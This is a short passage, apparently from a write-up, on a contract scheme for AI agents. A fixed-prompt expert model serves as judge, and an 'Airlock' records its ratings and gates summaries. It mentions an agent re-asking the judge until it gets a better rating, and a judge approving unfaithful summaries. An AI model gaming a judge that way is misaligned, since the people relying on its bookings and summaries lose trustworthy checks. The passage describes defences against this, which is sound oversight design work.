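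For conditions that require judgement, Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign the contract. The expert can be a particular model with a fixed prompt, and both parties agree to treat its verdict as the truth. In the travel contract, the expert rates hotels from photographs and reviews. The Airlock records each rating, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one.

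The Airlock can then guarantee that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. A gate can also ensure that no summary goes out without the judge's approval. If another agent relies on the summary being faithful, the proof also needs a limit on how often the judge approves an unfaithful one, and that limit must hold after every history the agents can produce.
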